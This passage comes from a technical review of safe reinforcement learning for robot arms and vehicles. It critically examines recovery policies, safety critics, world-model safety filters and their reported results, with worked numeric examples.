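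In the results table of Zhang and colleagues, all costs lie between 1.77 and 3.63. The limit was 25 unsafe steps in a 500-step episode. If the table counts unsafe steps per episode, every method took only 7% to 15% of the unsafe steps allowed.

Costs well below the limit would be odd. In the similar task in SafeRL-Kit, the unconstrained runner almost always broke the limit and earned more by doing so, so a policy that maximises its return under a limit of 25 should end up close to 25. The low costs would make sense if the safety requirement in training had been stricter than the stated 5%, but then the rivals may also have earned less return than the limit allowed.

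The costs could also be percentages, which would correspond to 9 to 18 unsafe steps per episode. All methods would then be within the limit, and the figures would look more natural. A third possibility is that the costs are discounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant 5% of unsafe steps adds up to about 5, so every method would again meet the limit. With a factor of 0.9, the total is only 0.5, so every method would exceed the limit.

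On the first two readings, the table gives no safety reason to prefer the two-agent method, because the competing methods also met the limit. A lower cost is a clear advantage only if a designer wants as few violations as possible. A designer who accepts 5% would want the highest return within that limit, and the competing on-policy methods had slightly higher returns.

### An unsafe agent at the controls

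The costs in the table also do not show how many violations happened during training. Half of the training actions came from the baseline agent, which had no incentive to avoid danger.

In SafeRL-Kit, the unconstrained policy for the runner committed a violation in 63% of all training steps. As a rough estimate, a baseline agent that behaved similarly would commit about 156,000 violations in its 250,000 steps, and the safe agent would add its own. An on-policy method that kept exactly to the 5% limit for 10 million steps would commit 500,000. The shorter training could therefore lead to fewer violations in total, even though they would be much more frequent.

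The total may be what matters for a robot that merely exceeds a speed limit. An arm that pushes a cup into a vase is different. Its baseline agent would start breaking vases as soon as it learned to push, and would continue throughout training because its reward does not depend on the vase. Recovery RL would block most of those pushes.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of off-policy methods. An on-policy method learns from the actions of the policy it is constraining, so the limit on that policy also applies to the training data. An off-policy method can explore with different actions, which the limit does not cover.

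COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the cost critic to restrict exploration. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the expected cost of the current action is 7, and moving the action by one unit in the direction of higher reward adds 2. The robot may explore up to (10 − 7)/2 = 1.5 units in that direction. If the expected cost is already above the limit, any exploration has to reduce it. In simulated running, navigation and driving tasks, COX-Q kept cost under control during data collection and needed few samples. They note that this depends on accurate cost estimates, which are not available early in training.

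The two-agent method could also let the safe agent act more often. This would be simple with a frozen baseline, because the baseline no longer learns from its own attempts. However, the safety critic would then have fewer violations to train on, and it needs some to learn what is dangerous. Recorded violations could make up for the shortage, as they do in Recovery RL.

### One average for all states

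The limit applies to the average of Q_safe over the states in the replay buffer, so very safe states can offset dangerous ones. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the limit is 9.5. Q_safe is 10, the maximum, in the 90% of stored states where the gripper is far from the vase, and 5 in the 10% where it is close. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so λ stops rising, even though half of the discounted steps that follow the states near the vase are unsafe.

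The stored states also differ from those the safe agent will meet when it works alone. Half of them come from the baseline agent, and others come from earlier versions of the safe agent. The limit becomes stricter than intended if the baseline spent a lot of time near the vase, because those states weigh heavily, and looser if most of the data come from harmless parts of the table.

*Feasible Actor-Critic*, by Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), addresses the first of these problems. A single multiplier can only respond to an average, so the method trains a second network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. The multiplier can be high near the vase and zero elsewhere. If the robot is moving too fast to stop, no action can make the state safe, and the state's multiplier keeps growing. A high multiplier can therefore indicate a state from which there is no safe way out. The two-agent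 method could also use a network of multipliers, but SafeRL-Kit found that such a network was even more sensitive to its step size than a single multiplier.

### When the baseline goes the wrong way

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the problem between two agents gives a policy that is only near-optimal. The runner's slightly lower return may be an example, since the best gait at full speed is not necessarily a good one to imitate at a lower speed.

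The loss can be much larger if the safe route requires a detour. Suppose the vase stands directly in front of the gripper, and an action consists of a forward and a sideways movement. The baseline proposes (1, 0). The safe agent could stop (0, 0), at a squared distance of 1 from the proposal, or move sideways (0, 1), at a squared distance of 2. Both actions are safe, so the safe agent chooses to stop because that is closer to the proposal. At the next step the baseline makes the same proposal, and the arm stays where it is.

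But if the vase is only slightly in the way, an action of (0.9, 0.3) may be enough to pass it, at a squared distance of only 0.1, and the safe agent goes round. The block in the arm experiment was also only slightly in the way.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in SPACE by letting the new policy learn from the reward too. SEditor's loss would favour the sideways movement because stopping loses more task value. Adding the task's Q function to the safe agent's loss would have a similar effect, but it would bring back the conflict between reward and safety that the split was meant to remove. It also wouldn't work with hand-built baselines that have no Q function.

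An experiment in SafeRL-Kit points to the same difficulty. Its Unrolling Safety Layer first trains a policy with a fixed penalty for exceeding the cost limit, then adjusts each action with up to 20 small corrections that lower the expected cost. With both parts, the runner broke its speed limit in 0.6% of steps. When the same corrections were applied to a policy trained without the penalty, it broke the limit in 39% of steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that the unconstrained policy's actions were too far from safe ones for small corrections to reach them. The two-agent method can make larger changes because it trains a new network instead of adjusting each action, but it also starts from a baseline that has learned nothing about safety.

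### From simulation to a real arm

Neither two-agent experiment used a real robot, but Andrychowicz and colleagues tested one of their HER policies, trained in simulation to pick up a box, on a real arm. It succeeded in only two of five attempts because it had been trained with exact box positions, and the camera system made small errors. After they retrained it with random position errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five.

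A baseline trained with HER can therefore work on hardware, but deploying a safe agent would be harder. A policy that stays as close as possible to the shortest path will pass obstacles closely, and an error of 1 cm could cause a collision. Adding random errors to the observations during training would probably make the policy keep a wider margin, provided the safety critic learned from the same noisy observations.

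## Recovery skills learned from demonstrations

The two-agent method learns what is dangerous while the robot practises its task, partly from the baseline agent's collisions. Between 2023 and January 2026, several groups instead trained the safety part on earlier experience before letting the robot practise. In the most developed of these methods, Failure-Aware RL, people also demonstrate how to get out of danger.

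### Learning to avoid danger before learning the task

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided training into three stages:

1. **Exploration.** A policy acts at random, and a safety critic learns from the violations that result.
2. **Recovery learning.** The recovery policy practises with the negative of the critic's risk estimate as its reward, so it learns to move to safer states.
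3. **Task training.** The task policy learns from the task reward, with takeovers as in Recovery RL.

The first two stages use no task reward, so the same safety part could in principle serve several tasks. It needs no demonstrations either, but the random exploration causes violations that would be unacceptable on most real robots.

Wang and colleagues also describe a deadlock that can occur when an obstacle stands directly between the robot and its target. The task policy moves the robot forward, the recovery policy moves it back, and the robot stays at the edge of the danger zone. This sometimes happened even after both policies had finished training, so the researchers gave the task policy an extra reward in risky states for proposing movements in the same direction as the recovery action.

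With the recovery policy switched off after training, task policies trained with the extra reward had average costs of 4.3 and 5.8, depending on the version. The average cost was 8.0 without the extra reward and 15.8 for a policy trained with no safety part. All four policies earned similar task rewards, so the task policy had learned some of the recovery behaviour itself while still performing the task. During training, however, the extra reward could not replace the takeovers. These results come from one simulated navigation environment.

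### Finding recoveries in old data

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, avoided exploration altogether. Their method, RbSL, trains on a fixed set of two million transitions per dataset, which a skilled policy and a random one recorded in simulated arm tasks. One policy takes a target position as input and learns to reach it. The recovery policy learns from a filtered part of the data:

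1. The filter removes every episode that earned no reward, which includes most of the random ones.
2. It then removes every episode in which the arm never entered the unsafe zone around the obstacle.

In the remaining episodes, the arm entered the unsafe zone and still reached the target, so each episode includes an example of leaving the zone. Cao and colleagues also changed the cost labels to make leaving easier to learn. If the costs of five steps are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, the new costs are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The fourth action takes the arm out of the zone, so the policy is no longer penalized for it.

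Across 14 combinations of task and dataset, RbSL succeeded in 73% of episodes on average, compared with 65% for the next best method. Its average cost of 1.2 was within the limit of 1.5. But in the pick-and-place task, its cost rose from 0.87 when all the data came from the skilled policy to 2.5 when only a tenth did.

The filter can find recoveries only if a violation can be undone. A robot arm can leave an unsafe zone and continue its task, but if it breaks a vase, the episode contains no recovery to learn from.

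RbSL does not learn from new experience after this training. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) added this later learning, using a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. An operator recorded 200 movements of a real Franka arm reaching for a target, and the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of them. After offline training, the original policy stayed frozen while a new one learned alongside it. The algorithm favoured whichever policy's action had the better balance of expected reward and cost.

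This fine-tuning reduced collisions from 50–60% of test runs to 20–30% in three arrangements of obstacles and targets that were not in the recordings. Success rose from 20–40% to 50–65%, with 20 runs per test. But the arm collided in 40–45% of runs during fine-tuning, and FOSP has no separate recovery policy to prevent those collisions.

### Three kinds of demonstration

*Failure-Aware RL* combines a pre-trained task policy with a recovery policy and a world model. The method, FARL for short, aims to prevent failures that a person would have to put right, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. It uses three kinds of demonstration:

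| Demonstration | What it shows | What learns from it | Amount in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Completing the task, though not perfectly | Task policy and world model | 20 trajectories |
| Recovery | Avoiding or escaping a near-failure | Recovery policy | 120 trajectories |
| Failure | Actions that end in a failure | World model | 20,000 to 200,000 transitions |

In simulation, a script produced the recoveries, and running the pre-trained task policy with added noise produced the failures. These failures therefore resembled the ones that exploration would cause later. On the real arm, a person produced all three kinds of data by remote control. To record a recovery, the operator waits until the robot is close to failing and then corrects it, according to the workshop version of *Failure-Aware RL*.

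FARL first trains both policies with behaviour cloning. It then uses the recorded data to improve them with the training objective of PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. This procedure comes from Uni-O4, an earlier method without a safety component and the main method FARL is compared with.

A policy that copies demonstrated recoveries is less exposed to errors in the safety critic than Recovery RL's model-free recovery policy. But it may not recover from a near-failure that differs from the demonstrated ones.

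### Looking a few steps ahead

Before the robot executes a proposed action, the world model predicts the consequences:

1. It compresses the current observation into a short list of numbers.
2. A part of the network called the constraint head estimates how likely the proposed action is to cause a failure at this step.
3. Another part predicts the next compressed state.
4. A decoder turns this state back into an observation, and the task policy chooses its next action from it.

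The model repeats steps 2 to 4 up to a fixed horizon H, and FARL adds up the results:

risk = sum of γ_risk^k · (predicted failure k steps ahead), for k = 0 to H

If the total is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Suppose γ_risk is 0.9, the threshold is 0.3, and the predictions for a push towards the vase are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The risk is 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 0.4 = 0.37, so the recovery policy takes over. If the model predicted only two steps ahead, the risk would be 0.08 and the push would proceed. The horizon therefore has to cover the time that the arm, or a rolling ball, needs to stop. The real arm took about five actions a second, so three steps lasted about 0.6 seconds.

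Recovery RL's critic learns to summarize the entire future in a single number, which becomes outdated as the task policy changes. FARL predicts with the current task policy at every step, so its predictions reflect changes in that policy even though the world model is frozen.

The prediction also assumes that the task policy will stay in control, whereas Recovery RL's critic accounts for the recovery policy taking over later. FARL may therefore intervene while there is still plenty of time to recover. A better recovery policy would not change this, because the risk estimate does not depend on it.

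Only the task policy changes during online training. The recovery policy stays frozen because there is too little failure data to train it further, and freezing it also made exploration safer in practice. PPO updates the task policy on the actions the robot executed, including those chosen by the recovery policy.

### Failures in simulation

*Failure-Aware RL* also introduces FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks adapted from the MetaWorld benchmark:

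- **Bounded Push:** push a puck to a target without letting it leave the workspace.
- **Bounded Soccer:** hit a ball into a goal without letting it roll out of bounds.
- **Fragile Push Wall:** push a fragile object to a target behind a wall without touching the wall.
- **Obstructed Push:** push an object to a target without hitting a vase.

Over a million steps of online training, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than Uni-O4 on average, and up to 65.8% fewer in a single task. Its returns were similar or higher.

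In two further tests, the researchers replaced one part of FARL at a time. One version used Recovery RL's type of safety critic in place of the world model. The other had no recovery policy. Instead, it sampled many action sequences, predicted their results with the world model, discarded the risky ones and chose the one with the highest expected return. The table gives the number of episodes with a failure:

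| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With sampling-based planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The advantage was by far the largest in the soccer task, where the ball keeps rolling after the arm touches it. In Obstructed Push, the differences of about 260 and 310 episodes were much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was more than 700 for FARL.

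Thananjeyan and colleagues found the opposite result in their block tasks, where planning worked better than a learned recovery policy. However, their planner minimized risk, while the one in FailureBench maximized return among plans that seemed safe enough. A plan chosen for its return can pass close to danger, so a small prediction error may cause a failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained their recovery policy without demonstrations to copy.

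Failures remained frequent even with FARL. In Fragile Push Wall, the agent failed 3,393 times in a million steps, or about once every 295 steps. At five actions a second, a real robot would need help about once a minute for more than two days. A reduction of 43.6% is a clear improvement, but a robot that failed this often could not train unattended.

### Why standard safe methods did badly

The researchers also started three single-policy methods from the same pre-trained policy: a Lagrangian version of PPO, Constrained Policy Optimization, and P3O, which adds a penalty for constraint violations to PPO. FARL's final return was between 2 and 12 times that of the best of these methods, depending on the task. *Failure-Aware RL* suggests that standard safe methods may be fundamentally incompatible with a pre-trained policy, because their objectives push the policy away from the behavior it learned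 in pre-training. The comparison covers returns but not failures, so it does not show whether these methods were safer than FARL.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, found a similar problem and largely solved it. In one of their simulated tasks, an off-policy Lagrangian method did worse when it started from a pre-trained policy than when it started from scratch. The robot stayed far below the cost limit and hardly improved. They identify two causes:

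- **Wrong cost estimates.** Most of the recorded actions were safe, and offline training deliberately raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. The policy therefore avoided anything new.
- **An unsuitable multiplier.** Offline training does not show which value of λ suits the policy at the start of online training, and the usual updates take a long time to find it.

Their method, Marvel, first re-estimates the value of the pre-trained policy on the recorded data, without the extra cost for unfamiliar actions. It then adjusts λ with a faster controller, similar to the one used by Stooke and colleagues. With these changes, a single policy soon reached a much higher return within the cost limit.

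An unsuitable λ could also have reduced the Lagrangian method's returns in FailureBench. The low returns there are good evidence against using standard methods unchanged, but only weak evidence that a pre-trained policy needs a separate recovery policy.

### What the theorem assumes

*Failure-Aware RL* includes a theorem meant to explain why preventing failures can also improve performance. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more total reward the action leads to than the policy's average action in the same state. The theorem makes three assumptions:

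1. The task policy sometimes proposes risky actions. Let p be the probability that it does.
2. The recovery policy chooses a safe action with a probability of at least 1 − ε_rec.
3. Safe actions have a higher advantage than risky ones, by at least δ on average.

It concludes that:

FARL's improvement ≥ baseline's improvement + p · δ · (1 − ε_rec) − a term proportional to ε_rec

The proof compares the average advantage in a state with and without takeovers:

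- **Without takeovers:** (1 − p) · A_safe + p · A_risky
- **With takeovers:** (1 − p) · A_safe + p · A_recovery

The difference is p · (A_recovery − A_risky). If a fifth of the proposed actions are risky and each replacement is better by 5, the average gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The theorem thus means that replacing actions with better ones helps, and the third assumption is already that the replacements are better.

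As first stated, that assumption does not even guarantee this. Suppose pushing through the vase has an advantage of −4, a detour has +2 and a retreat has −6. The two safe actions average −2, which is better than −4, so the assumption holds with δ = 2. But if the recovery policy always retreats, each takeover replaces −4 with −6 and makes the result worse. The workshop version fixes this by assuming that the recovery policy's own safe actions are better than the task policy's risky ones, which is almost the same as assuming the conclusion.

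The assumption is true for some tasks but not others. A puck that leaves the workspace can no longer reach its target, so preventing this failure also helps with the task. In the cup example, the shortest path goes through the vase, so the risky action has the higher advantage and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem also has little bearing on learning. Its proof uses the average advantage of a policy's own actions as the baseline's improvement, and this average is zero by definition. The theorem therefore compares the same policy with and without takeovers, before training has changed it.

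### Fifty episodes on a real arm

*Failure-Aware RL* tested FARL on a Franka arm in three tasks: pushing an object past a wall, pushing an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its way, and kicking a ball across uneven artificial turf. Each method trained for 50 episodes per task. According to the paper's project page, FARL and Uni-O4 started from the same policy and explored with the same amount of noise.

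In the robot tests, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average. This figure is not comparable with the 43.6% from simulation, because the robot tests counted failing steps instead of failing episodes. Suppose two methods each fail in five episodes, but the object touches the wall for eight steps per failure with the first method and two steps with the second. The second method then has 75% fewer failing steps, although a person has to intervene just as often.

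The reported 11.3% rise in performance also needs care. It is FARL's own improvement from before online training to after it, averaged over the tasks. Calculated in the same way, Uni-O4 improved by 15.0%:

| Task | Uni-O4 before | Uni-O4 after | FARL before | FARL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing past a wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Pushing with a moving obstacle | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
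| Soccer | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

FARL finished with a higher return in two of the three tasks, but it had also started higher in all three. Both methods began with the same policy, so the difference at the start must come from chance or from differences in how the returns were measured, for example if the recovery policy was already active. The results therefore suggest that FARL prevented failures with little loss of performance, but they do not suggest that it learned faster.

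Fifty episodes are enough to detect a large difference in safety between two methods, but too few to measure precisely how safe the better one is. If one method failed in 15 of 50 episodes and the other in 4, chance alone would be unlikely to produce that difference. But 4 failures in 50 are consistent with a true failure rate from 2% to 19%, and even 50 episodes without a failure could not rule out a rate of 5%. These calculations treat the episodes as independent, but episodes from one training session share the same changing policy. Repeating the whole session several times, as Shithil and Liu did, would give better evidence.

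The robot tests also don't show what happens over a long training run. At 500 steps per episode, 50 episodes would be 25,000 steps, a fortieth of the training in FailureBench. This matters because on-policy methods such as PPO need many steps, too many for real robots according to *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026). A task policy that trained for longer would probably change more and might reach states that none of the demonstrations cover.

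### What the demonstrations cost

For each task, the operator spent 10 to 20 minutes of remote control on each kind of demonstration, or 30 to 60 minutes on all three, and recorded 40 to 80 trajectories. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a study of robot training data, measured about 48 seconds per remote-controlled demonstration, including the time to reset the scene. At that speed, 40 to 80 trajectories would take 32 to 64 minutes, so the trajectory count probably covers all three kinds. An even split would mean roughly 13 to 27 deliberate failures per task, none of which count towards the failures during training.

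These failures did little damage because the researchers only assumed that the object was fragile. Each failure could break a real glass, unless the operator replaced it with a sturdy object that moved in the same way. The simulated experiments used far more failure data: 20,000 to 200,000 transitions, which would take between 1 and 11 hours to record on a real arm at five actions a second. The simulated results therefore do not show how well FARL works with 20 minutes of failures.

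A recovery demonstration takes more work than an ordinary one because the operator has to set up a failure, check that it is a useful one, steer the robot out of it and reset the equipment (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *EgoRecovery*). But ordinary demonstrations alone did not teach the robot to recover. In four real tasks, a policy trained on 50 successful demonstrations completed 37.5% of attempts from normal starting positions, but none from positions where something had already gone wrong. Adding 300 videos of people doing the tasks successfully raised the success rate from normal positions to 45%, but the policy still completed no attempts from the failure positions.

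There are several ways to reduce the work:

- **Demonstrate only the retreat.** Shithil and Liu argue that a recovery policy needs fewer demonstrations than a task policy because it only has to move the robot back to safety. They still used 150 per task in simulation, which would take about two hours at 48 seconds each.
- **Reload failures in a simulator.** For *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark of failure recovery, operators start from a saved failure and can record several different recoveries from it.
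- **Film people.** Ge and colleagues recorded people correcting failures with their own hands, which produced about ten times as many examples per hour. Because a hand moves differently from a gripper, the robot learned only the timing and size of each correction from the videos. It still needed 50 recovery demonstrations on the robot itself.
- **Practise in simulation.** Daneshmand and colleagues trained recovery policies for simulated walking robots by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. This took 3 to 10 million steps per robot, and still produced the unreliable recovery policy for Ant described above. For another robot, the reward earned in this practice did not predict how well recovery would work later, but a short test from states close to a fall did.

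Whether FARL saves human effort depends on how long the robot trains and how much time or damage each failure causes. Uni-O4 also needs the task demonstrations, so FARL adds only the 20 to 40 minutes spent on safety demonstrations. If a person needs one minute to deal with each failure, FARL has to prevent 20 to 40 failures to make up for this. With a 73.1% reduction in failures, the baseline would have to fail at least 27 times. A robot that trains for only 50 episodes would rarely fail that often, so the extra demonstrations are worthwhile mainly in longer training or when each failure causes expensive damage.

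## Safety critics in unfamiliar situations

A learned safety critic outputs a risk estimate for any input, even one unlike its training data, and the estimate alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. For example, a critic trained only on pushes against a heavy vase may output a low risk for a push against a light wine glass, and the robot will then continue the push.

One response is to train the critic to overestimate risk, as *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* does. Even with a risk threshold of zero, some failures still happened in its experiments, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Another response is to measure how well the data support each prediction and let the safety correction policy take over when support is weak. Researchers have tried this with world models and, in a method called SEVI, with a critic like Recovery RL's.

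### The reachability value

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the risk estimate with a reachability value. This is the worst safety margin that the robot will meet from now on if it responds as well as it can. The margin is positive in safe states and negative in failures:

value = min(present margin, value of the next state after the best action)

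The gripper from the earlier example needs 6 cm to stop. If it brakes 5 cm from the vase, its distance falls from 5 cm to 2, 0 and then −1 cm, so the value is −1. If it brakes 8 cm away, the value is 2.

Unlike the estimates of Recovery RL's critic, the reachability value does not depend on the current task policy, so one filter can protect any task policy or a human operator. The filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is below a small positive threshold, a safety policy instead chooses the action with the highest value.

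Training a neural network on this recursion requires a discount factor:

value = (1 − γ) · margin + γ · min(margin, value of the next state after the best action)

When the gripper is 5 cm from the vase, the value is almost exactly −1 at γ = 0.9999, −0.05 at γ = 0.9, and +0.39 at γ = 0.85. The positive value would pass as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) started γ at 0.85 in its manipulation tasks and raised it to 0.9999 during training.

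### Safety filters inside a world model

A robot's safety margin around a vase can be measured as a distance, but no such formula exists for how close it is to spilling sweets from a bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a world model, which compresses the camera images into a latent state. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states are failures. The value function and the safety policy then train entirely on sequences predicted by the world model, so nobody has to demonstrate a recovery, and this stage causes no further failures on the robot.

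The world model does need examples of failure. For a Franka arm picking up an open bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of random movement, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. They then applied the safety filter to a task policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and only one sweet fell in three of those four runs. A second policy with a safe grip performed as well with the filter as without it.

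In simulation, a gripper had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a critic trained on SQRL's risk objective, which used the same world model and had its own safety policy:

| Method | Success | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
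| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so the reachability filter toppled blocks in only four fewer runs than the risk critic with a threshold of 0.1. This difference is less clear than the effect of changing the risk critic's threshold.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the Skittles filter in situations it had not been trained on. It still prevented spills with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. They suggest that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar to those used in training, but the world model mispredicted how they would move.

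### When the world model predicts an impossible escape

Seo and colleagues give an example of such a wrong prediction. They trained a world model of a simulated car on data in which the car never entered a danger zone. When they used the model to predict a drive into the zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A safety policy trained on such predictions can learn to drive into danger as a way to reach safety. The predicted state also looks ordinary, so checking that state alone would miss the error.

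Their method, UNISafe, checks the whole transition instead. Five small networks (ten for the car) learn from the same data to predict the next latent state, each giving a most likely value and a spread. The measure of uncertainty is:

disagreement = spread of the pooled predictions − average spread of the single predictions

Suppose a block may fall either way when the robot pulls it. If all five networks predict the same wide spread of outcomes, the pooled spread is no wider, and the disagreement is zero. More data would not remove this uncertainty. If each network instead predicts a different outcome with a narrow spread, the pooled spread is much wider than any single network's, which indicates that the networks were trained on too few similar cases.

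UNISafe counts a transition as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold, so the safety policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known failures. If even the safety policy's action leads to high disagreement, the robot stops and a person has to step in.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data. For a real robot that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower without toppling it, they held out 30 trajectories. For each trajectory, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of the steps stayed below, and they took the 28th lowest of these 30 levels as the threshold. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 90% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of unfamiliar dangers the filter misses.

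### How much the uncertainty check helps

In the Jenga test, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the original latent safety filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The recorded movements do not change when the filter intervenes, so this test measures how well the filter prevents collapses but not whether the robot can still finish its turn.

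A simulated task with 1,000 runs per method measured both. The robot had to remove the middle block from a stack of three:

| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

With a different task policy, learned from demonstrations, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 4% without a filter. Seo and colleagues also trained two filters with deliberately pessimistic values and no measure of uncertainty. These failed in 33% and 41% of runs, more often than the original filter.

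The benefit depends on how well the data cover the danger. In a car task, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 safe trajectories and added random ones, some of which ended in collisions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%:

| Random trajectories added | Original filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
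| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

Checking for uncertainty made no difference here when there were plenty of recorded failures. It is therefore most useful when failures are too expensive to record in large numbers, as they are on most real robots.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement between networks is only an indirect measure of their error. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned from the normal surface, so they made the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

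Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras then show. When the error grows, their filter considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and uses the lowest value among them. They tested this in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they fed the world model delayed camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters, which included UNISafe. But although the method starts cautiously, after that it becomes more careful only after an error appears.

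UNISafe can also be too cautious. When a simulated robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe often classified states as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled.

Some outcomes are uncertain even in familiar situations. A fried egg may slide off a spatula cleanly or flip over, depending on how much oil is underneath. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) train the safety policy against the worst plausible outcome. This lowered the failure rate of a safety filter on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%.

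Measuring uncertainty cannot make up for information missing from the latent state. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that latent safety controllers can act unsafely when the latent state does not reveal the hazard. If a safe and a dangerous situation have the same latent state, the controller has to treat them alike, so it either allows an unsafe action in the dangerous situation or blocks a harmless one in the safe situation.

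Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calculate the minimum share of safe actions that a filter must refuse in order to block every recorded dangerous action. They sort recorded actions into groups with similar latent states and movements. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions fall into groups that also contain a dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 20% of the safe actions to block all the dangerous ones. In a visual navigation task, this share was lowest when a separate image encoder was trained only on the safety labels. The filter built on that encoder refused the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals. This result is a reason to give the safety component its own image encoder.

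### SEVI's critic with four outputs

SEVI, by Shithil and Liu, needs no world model. They argue that long predictions become unreliable in tasks with a lot of contact and few recorded failures. SEVI keeps the switching rule of Recovery RL but changes the critic, which outputs four numbers for each state and action:

- **m** is the risk estimate on a scale without limits, where 0 stands for a risk of 50%. A fixed formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), converts it to a probability.
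- **ν** (nu) is the amount of evidence behind m.
- **α and β** describe how noisy the training targets are. The expected noise is β/(α − 1).

The uncertainty of the risk estimate is the noise divided by the evidence:

uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

The variance of an average works in the same way, since it equals the variance of a single measurement divided by the number of measurements. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. In the USB task these thresholds were 0.65 and 0.45, which would give the following decisions for three invented actions:

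| Action | m | Risk | ν | α | β | Uncertainty | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | −1.1 | 0.25 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2/(10 · 2) = 0.1 | Task |
| Familiar and dangerous | 1.1 | 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2/(10 · 2) = 0.1 | Recovery |
| Unfamiliar | −1.1 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/(2 · 2) = 0.5 | Recovery |

The critic learns from the same recursive risk target as Recovery RL's. Its loss has one term for fitting the targets and another that penalises confident errors:

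penalty = |target − m| · (2ν + α)

With an error of 2, the familiar action above would have a penalty of 2 × 23 = 46 and the unfamiliar one 2 × 7 = 14. The network can therefore reduce its loss by outputting less evidence where its predictions are poor. Like Recovery RL, SEVI trains two critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates. It also uses the higher of their uncertainty estimates.

### Setting the thresholds and training the recovery policy

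Before online training, Shithil and Liu ran the critic on 50 successful and 50 failed held-out attempts. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions without accepting or rejecting nearly everything. Raising or lowering both thresholds by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 9% in every task. They do not report the effect on unsafe events, which a safety threshold should affect more directly.

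The recovery policy learned offline from 150 human demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the real one. The 200 demonstrations would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at 48 seconds each, almost as long as one of the three-hour training sessions. The policy was trained both to choose actions with a low estimated risk and to stay close to the demonstrated actions.

SEVI's reward for recovery leaves out uncertainty, so its recovery policy can move the robot towards states that are rare in the critic's training data, as long as their estimated risk is low. UNISafe's safety policy learns to avoid such states. Staying close to the demonstrations should reduce this problem for SEVI, but only near the situations that the operator recorded.

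### Results on a real arm and in simulation

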